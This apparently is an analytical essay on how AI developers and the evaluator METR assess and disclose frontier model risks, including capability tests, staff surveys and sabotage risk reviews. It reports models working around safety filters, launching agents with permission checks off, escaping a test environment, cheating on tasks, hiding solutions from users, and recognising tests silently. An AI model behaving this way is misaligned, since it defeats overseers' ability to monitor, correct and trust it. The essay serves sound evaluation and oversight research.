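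Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably falls short. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, they objected that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. If one qualified chemist in five could have got world-class help from the model, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of the three could. The reviewers also estimated from wages and computing prices that people doing the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so a larger budget might have raised its score. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of its unpublished evidence on these weapons. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement adds only a little support for the verdict, because they could not see the material most likely to expose an error.

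### Strong scores and safe verdicts

In 2025 developers explained their verdicts much less fully. That June, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers rarely explained why they treated strong results as signs of safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't say what result would show that they could. Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores to compare them with.

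Stein-Perlman also thought weak elicitation was hiding what the models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, one result rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman described his examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

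The Mythos 5.1 card answers much of the complaint about explanations. Anthropic gives a rationale for each automated weapons test, compares the model with people where it can, and lists the weaknesses it based its verdict on. The complaint about elicitation still applies, as the dispute over the RNA task shows.

Developers have also begun to concede that their models have dangerous abilities. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as meeting CB-1, a lower threshold for models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", a level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Once a developer concedes this, the case for safety depends on filters, access controls and security. Readers then need evidence that these work,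 which a capability score cannot provide.

### What the reports leave out

Two studies measured how much developers disclose. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. Its 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks cover details such as the number of questions, the grading and the model version. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

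Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly somewhere in the three developers' reports, eight of them in full. All three developers failed the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. The developers met fewer criteria for any single test, with Anthropic meeting at most 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind at most five of 19.

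Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that did not show in the format OpenAI chose. Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken the harder version.

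Anthropic's account of the RNA task in the Mythos 5.1 card would do better against STREAM. It gives the number of attempts, the time and computing limits, the source of the human scores and the results under a second set of conditions. But Anthropic still doesn't say what would overturn the overall verdict. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. They had chosen three of the most detailed reports available, so their counts probably make the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was.

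More detail about benchmarks will help less if developers stop relying on them. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered benchmarks the only tests whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret. Yet the exercises that decided the CB-2 verdict depended on expert judgement. Anthropic has also stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research because recent models beat the best human scores. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, sometimes collected through surveys.

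In the second study, *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, for information on who had done the testing and on what terms. They scored each report on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, which might reveal a bias. Seven specified the evaluators' access and resources. Three covered how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly concerned people hired to provide human scores. None stated what change to a model would make the report's findings out of date.

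The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report whose authors openly justified having no outside review could earn full marks for that item. On the same list, the Mythos 5.1 card is fairly good on access. Anthropic names several testing partners and states which version of the model each section covers. For the weapons tests, it gives the experts' fields but no information about their conflicts of interest. That omission matters more now that so much depends on the experts' opinions.

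### Evaluation awareness

An alignment assessment covers how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users or evades controls. Redwood Research argued in 2026 that these assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of sessions when it thinks it is in real use, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of sessions, a fifth of the true rate.

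Developers often track test awareness by counting how often a model writes that it may be under test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, TheZvi quotes Anthropic acknowledging this problem. Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be under test less often than its predecessor, but other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. TheZvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting results much, and predicted that later models would recognise tests more often but mention them less.

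For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that turns activity inside the model into plain-language descriptions, and had another Claude model compare these with what Mythos 5.1 wrote. The analysis found cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. In one pattern, it knowingly failed a test of whether it would refuse a request, while its internal activity suggested that it took the setting to be fake. Evaluation awareness can therefore also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. The transcripts came mostly from an early version and from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common any of this is.

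More direct evidence that alignment assessments miss things came from outside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught recent incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. One partner also saw Fable 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The partner investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw.

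By September, the cybersecurity incidents had made Anthropic less certain about alignment risk, and it had raised its rating from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, had argued that the risk was very low because Anthropic had given Fable 5 that rating and Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Arguing by comparison saves work, but a mistake about one model carries over to every model compared with it.

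Developers now concede much of Redwood's point. Anthropic admits that its automated audit, which runs about 4,100 test investigations on each model, only thinly covers very long tasks and several AI agents working together. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring and concluded that audits should not depend only on reading a model's reasoning. These admissions make the cards more honest, but readers still cannot tell how far a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in real use.

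### The developers' case

Developers can address part of this problem by watching their models do real work. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or started other agents with permission checks switched off. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. An outsider who collected 5,000 responses would have had less than a 40% chance of seeing one.

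Developers can also see how a model was trained. Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that the habit had spread to other exercises. Outside testers might have noticed the guessing but could not have traced it to the training, so the public knows about the mistake only because Anthropic chose to report it. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

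Developers do publish some unflattering findings. When Anthropic left the solution to a coding task within Mythos 5.1's reach, about 70% of the time the model used it without telling the user. Developers also correct their cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 first reported a score of 74.72% on a web-search benchmark, then lowered it to 74.01% after better checks found nine more cases of cheating. A correction that small does the company almost no harm. Other revisions add facts that only the developer could know. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI (2026) updated some of Astra's alignment tests almost three weeks after release and added the new results to the card, so anyone citing a card should note the version's date.

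The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much more damaging disclosure. Anthropic also acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. This admission is credible because it runs against the company's interests.

The reassurance that came with the admission deserves more caution. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It may be right, but by its own account, an attacker could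 have got in by taking a red-teaming job, and that person's conversations would probably have been among the 378. If staff drew their 30 from that group, any given transcript had only an 8% chance of being read.

It is harder for outsiders to judge whether secrecy is justified. A full set of weapons questions or a list of a model's most useful answers could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues accept both concerns and suggest publishing a single example with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, and having an independent party confirm any details that must stay private. Outside reviewers with confidential access sometimes disagree with a developer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Fear of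 helping attackers cannot explain why a developer leaves out how many experts it consulted, how it paid them or, at least in general terms, what would have changed its mind.

The claim that nobody else publishes as much is largely true of the companies with the most detailed cards. Reed and colleagues found that some competitors had published no report at all for their leading models. Staufer and colleagues gave their lowest scores to reports from Mistral and on DeepSeek's R1 model, which averaged 0.22. The seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes) averaged about 0.98, somewhat better than the 0.80 average for the 13 by developers. But all seven scored zero on the item covering how evaluators were chosen, what they were paid and what conflicts of interest they had.

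## Staff judgement as evidence: Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

By early 2026, Anthropic had already begun to shift from automated tests of AI research to staff opinion. It surveyed 16 members of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and used their answers as the main support for its claim that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, later obtained the survey questions and corresponded with Anthropic about the answers, so outsiders know more than usual about how the company reached its result.

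### What the survey had to rule out

Anthropic worries that a model able to do research could speed up AI progress until existing safety checks no longer work. One of its warning thresholds, "AI R&D-4", is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must publish an argument identifying the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company has reduced them.

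In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks. Only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold. In another test, the model made a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a chip, run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model used an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). With the standard scaffold, its best result was 190 times.

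Anthropic wrote in the card that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the margin was unclear. The summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, sounds more confident, describing the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The two statements are compatible, because automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior researcher, but the same survey was the main evidence for both.

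### Sixteen answers

Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether staff saw a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It included people from general research and infrastructure roles because its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models.

At first, 11 of the 16 answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It had some reason to, since several of them had given answers that were hard to reconcile with the model doing the job, such as doubting that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

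The system card includes both the original split and the follow-up. In the later Risk Report, Anthropic gave only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Someone who read only the Risk Report would think the staff had been unanimous from the start.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may have understood its employee correctly, but it counted its own interpretation as a "no" from that person. METR proposed a more accurate wording, that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. In its original review, METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant fault. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

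Five positive answers would not necessarily have put the model over the threshold. Anthropic had not set a required number in advance, and it expected a model at that level to get many positive answers across most kinds of work. But a result of "five of 16 think it likely or already possible" would have been poor support for a claim of very low risk.

### METR's objections

METR published the review on 8 May 2026. The original version contained nine objections, of which METR rated five significant and four minor. METR rated none critical, its label for a fault serious enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion.

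The most damaging objection to the survey was that its answer options could not distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. A larger sample would not have helped, because every respondent would have had the same options.

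METR also thought the wording might encourage low answers. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", a stricter level of safeguards, and Anthropic told staff in the opening lines that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether Opus 4.6 needed those safeguards. The central question was in a table about abilities of a human researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing a minor issue and did not object to telling people what a survey is for.

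It gave the same rating to the follow-up messages. An employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. Even without pressure, the follow-up could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question, or would have become less confident on reflection, nobody would have found out.

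METR considered the sample size a minor weakness too. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and none had thought a replacement likely, as many as 17% of its technical staff could have held that view, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure measures only how many staff hold the view, and they could all agree and still be wrong.

A further minor objection was that the Risk Report overstated what the staff's answers ruled out. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the report left out "modest". The word seems to have mattered, since a new scaffold had more than doubled the model's best result in the kernel test.

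Two of the significant objections would apply even to a perfect survey, because Anthropic could be wrong about the danger even if the employees answered the question correctly. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for the automation of other dangerous fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably true but wanted to see the argument. Second, a model might greatly accelerate AI progress without completely replacing any researcher, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

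### Felt and measured speed

METR's remaining objection was that people are poor judges of what AI does for their work. It based this on its own randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

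Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer on average with AI. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even the low end was a slowdown.

The finding about speed soon became dated. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers returning from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speed-up. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, which removed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. In February 2026 METR said it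 would redesign the experiment and that the true speed-up had probably grown.

The original trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, but it supports METR's objection only indirectly. The programmers in the trial thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, the model was further from replacing a researcher than they believed, and the company's conclusion was safer than the survey suggested. But the staff also had to predict what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet. The trial did not test such predictions, and METR was especially sceptical of them when they came from people who had spent little time with the model.

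The same 16 employees also estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Anthropic reported answers from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which means doubled output. The mean was 152%, but if only one person answered 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%. Some of the spread must reflect real differences between jobs. Without measured output to compare the answers with, a reader cannot tell how much of the spread is error.

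### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report.

METR's confidence came largely from evidence outside the report. It had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. This is well short of the week-long projects that Anthropic's staff said the model could not manage alone. METR also drew on early results from MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

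Some of this evidence became available only after release. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, and the survey had asked about the next three months. Those months were over by the time METR published, so the absence of public reports was a partial check on the employees' forecast. Anthropic could not have used that check when it decided to release the model, and a developer will again need adequate evidence before releasing the next one.

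Anthropic also had better evidence than the survey. It wrote in the system card that its staff had found many real research tasks that the model failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Such failures are direct evidence about the threshold, because a model that often fails a junior researcher's routine tasks cannot fully replace that researcher. But Anthropic did not publish the number of failures or describe the tasks in that part of the card. It gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and some analysis of how the model was used internally. METR found this material meaningful, but not enough without the outside evidence.

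METR and Anthropic worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and could redact sensitive information, though METR could indicate where it had done so. Anthropic redacted nothing. Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a power METR hopes to remove from future agreements. Anthropic did not use the veto, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers would have had some reason to ask questions if the review had not appeared. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

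METR examined the arguments in other developers' risk reports in a similar way. For Anthropic's Risk Report, it advised readers to use the original version of its review, which covers the report as first published. In the updated version, METR credits Anthropic with corrections that it only expected the company to make.

### Later measurements by the developers themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published several other measures of how much research their models do.

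| Measure | Basis | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Opinions of 16 Anthropic staff | None expected a replacement within three months, after follow-up; one gave no direct answer |
| Poll on Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Estimates by 130 Anthropic research staff | Median of about four times the output |
| Code merged, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's software records | Eight times as much per person per day as in 2021–2024 |
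| R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | Anthropic's work records, rated by its own models | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development |
| "Research intern", September 2026 | OpenAI's own measurements | Goal reached |

The March poll, which gentic.news reported, had a much larger sample than the survey on Opus 4.6. The median estimate rose from two to four times, but the two groups of staff were different and used different models, so the comparison does not show how much of the rise came from the newer model. The poll also relied on people's sense of their own speed, which had misled the programmers in METR's first trial.

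Counting code avoids that problem, but a model may write longer code than a person would to do the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figure to estimate how much more its researchers were achieving overall. He calculated that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, on the large assumption that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

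Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers much more work than a survey could. It uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

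Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so Claude was in effect assessing itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. If the rater wrongly moved one in ten collaborative tasks up to the "leads" level, the true share in August would be about 19%. Such an error could hardly explain the whole rise. Staff already used Claude heavily in February, so if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the same error would have pushed February's figure well above 1%. Outsiders could check more if people outside Anthropic rated a random sample of the same tasks and published how often they agreed with Claude.

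The index is also weak evidence about speed, because it records who did the work, and a team could hand a quarter of its tasks to a model without finishing any sooner. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help to speed up the development of future models. The February figure does fit the survey's conclusion, since a model that led less than 1% of the work was not replacing many researchers. But the figure comes from the same company and describes how staff used the model, not what it might have done with better tools.

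OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based the claim on its own measurements. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result.

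The definition makes the claim more modest than the job title suggests. In February Anthropic had already written that Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria, but still judged it unable to replace them. So one company could announce an "intern" and another rule out a "replacement" without contradiction, even if their models were equally capable. The companies' incentives also differed, because OpenAI had publicly promised an intern by September 2026 and success was good publicity, while a finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have brought Anthropic extra safety obligations. Anthropic reduced this conflict of interest by publishing the kind of safety argument the threshold requires, even though it judged that the model had not crossed it.

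OpenAI's supporting figures mostly describe how much work it gives to AI agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* argued that the company's figure of 3.1 workdays showed how much it was handing over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI, and OpenAI's charts of success rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Human help fits OpenAI's definition, which requires only that the system work under direction. The missing outcomes are a bigger problem. If agents clearly succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 20 and leave 20 in doubt, a chart without the doubtful ones shows 75% success, while the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

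### What a better survey would ask

METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also asked for neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of each respondent's access to the model and how long they had it. For its own study of AI use at work, METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers.

Choosing suitable respondents is harder than finding more of them. Anthropic explained in a footnote to its system card that the heaviest users know the model best but may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use it cannot say much about its limits. Reporting the two groups' answers separately would show whether they differ with experience.

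Questions about particular tasks would also help, because an engineer may know how often a model's experiment code fails without being able to judge whether the model could replace a colleague. Epoch AI has proposed a standard catalogue of the work involved in AI research, and survey designers could use it to ask how much AI helps with each part. The survey could also include forecasts that anyone at the company can later check, such as whether the model will finish a named project without help by a given date. Over several releases, Anthropic could then learn which employees predict well and give their answers more weight.

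Follow-up questions are reasonable when answers conflict, but the company should ask everyone or a random sample, ideally through someone who does not manage the respondents or need a particular result. It should publish the first answers beside the revised ones, and decide beforehand what result would count against the claim.

Anthropic changed some of this with its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It surveyed 18 staff, only two more than for Opus 4.6, and reported the results in the model's April 2026 system card. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it held none and published the answers unchanged.

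Anthropic also gave more weight to a different kind of evidence. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes how Anthropic began to combine many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. The method estimates each test's difficulty from the results of many models, so Anthropic can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. If scores start to rise faster, AI may be accelerating research even though it has not fully replaced anyone. This partly answers METR's objection about acceleration. But Anthropic can detect a faster pace from the scores only once the better models exist, and METR had asked for earlier signs, such as changes in the efficiency of training methods or in research spending.

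Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports did not become routine. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold it to its public mission, can request an external review of a report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) says the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition. Zvi thought it should at least request one for the next.

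## Outside review of confidential evidence: METR and the developers' risk reports

METR's review of the staff survey was one of several in which it judged Anthropic's risk arguments using confidential material. In such reviews, the developer's staff write the argument because they know the model and hold the records. An outside reviewer then reads the unredacted version, asks questions and publishes an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer can criticise the developer's case without building its own.

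### The 2025 pilot

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on "sabotage risk" from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model with harmful aims acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. It relied heavily on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

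The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR worked with Anthropic. On 20 August Anthropic sent a draft of the report to a small team at METR, who could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also gave METR sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR could read a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

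METR then listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether training had penalised the model for writing down deceptive reasoning, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and whether Anthropic was holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential. Each confirmation is an attestation, a formal statement by a company that a fact is true. METR published the questions but did not have permission to publish the answers.

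METR checked the answers in two ways. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the company's. If one in five relevant employees had known that an answer was false, interviewing a randomly chosen one would have had a 20% chance of exposing it, and interviewing ten would have had an 89% chance.

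Follow-up questions were more useful. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of staff breaking its safety policy in connection with sabotage.

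The question about training pressure mattered because it bore on METR's main disagreement with the report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could hardly conceal dangerous goals, since it would have to plan the concealment without any written reasoning. METR thought that keeping quiet about a goal might be simple enough to become a habit, especially if training had discouraged the model from writing such things down. The model might also recognise tests without writing about it, which would weaken the alignment tests that much of Anthropic's argument relied on. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

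An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

### Weighing text that readers cannot see

Anthropic said it removed text from its public report on Claude Opus 4.6 if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether the stated reason for a redaction is true or whether the missing passage undermines the argument. METR could compare the public and confidential versions, and it judged the redactions in both sabotage reports by the same four criteria.

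| Criterion | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: how much is missing, and of what kind | Fairly small cuts on data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked by a footnote |
| Justification: whether the stated reasons hold | Yes | Largely; METR would have added "operational security" to one label |
| Balance: whether secrecy is worth the loss to the public | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
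| Materiality: whether the missing text affects METR's assessment | Only the comparisons between models | Little influence on the conclusions |

Materiality is the most useful criterion for a reader because METR's findings on it show which steps of the argument can be judged from the visible text and which have to be taken on METR's word. In the pilot report, the material redactions included an estimate of how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) had increased between models. Anthropic used the estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR thought secrecy was appropriate but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed, and the public version now states that METR received the estimate. METR could not directly verify the figure and had to rely on Anthropic for it.

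The criteria cover only text that the developer included in its full report and then redacted. While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR learned other facts in private correspondence, and it did not judge whether Anthropic should have included each of them. A developer could leave an awkward fact out of both the full and redacted versions and still get a good assessment of its redactions.

### Two reviews of one report

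The review of the Opus 4.6 report took less time. Anthropic shared the report on 11 February 2026, METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. METR again read the unredacted text and the internal team's draft critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR does not mention staff interviews or a checklist of attestations in its description of the process.

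METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was less satisfied with the support for that conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the alignment assessment, and METR marked its agreement with this claim as "uncertain". METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial.

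METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more than 10% of the time. METR warned that its comparisons between the two models were not rigorous. Cheating on a task is far less serious than a concealed plan, but an assessment that misses cheating may miss other things too.

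METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, apart from the survey of 16 employees. METR added that it was more confident in its verdict because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Some of the private answers reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check to see whether these exercises looked worse than the rest, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention, and said that the model's real performance was probably lower than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more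 worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report in response to these exchanges, and METR then wrote a second review, in which it dropped two significant and six minor issues. One was its objection that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that training was unlikely to produce such goals. Its ratings of the other three main claims did not change. Anthropic could fix an argument in a few days, but it had not supplied the measurements METR wanted of how well the model could reason without writing anything down.

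Anthropic had not yet updated the public report when METR published, so METR released a review of each version. METR (2026) recommended the review of the February version because that review assessed the report as METR had originally received it. The second review criticizes the improved report more mildly, and its appendix lists the issues that METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions. METR followed the same practice with its May 2026 review of the section on automated research.

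As with the May review, Anthropic had a veto and did not use it. However, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail.

### One assessment across four companies

METR wrote the argument itself in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole, including unreleased models, from 16 February to 16 March.

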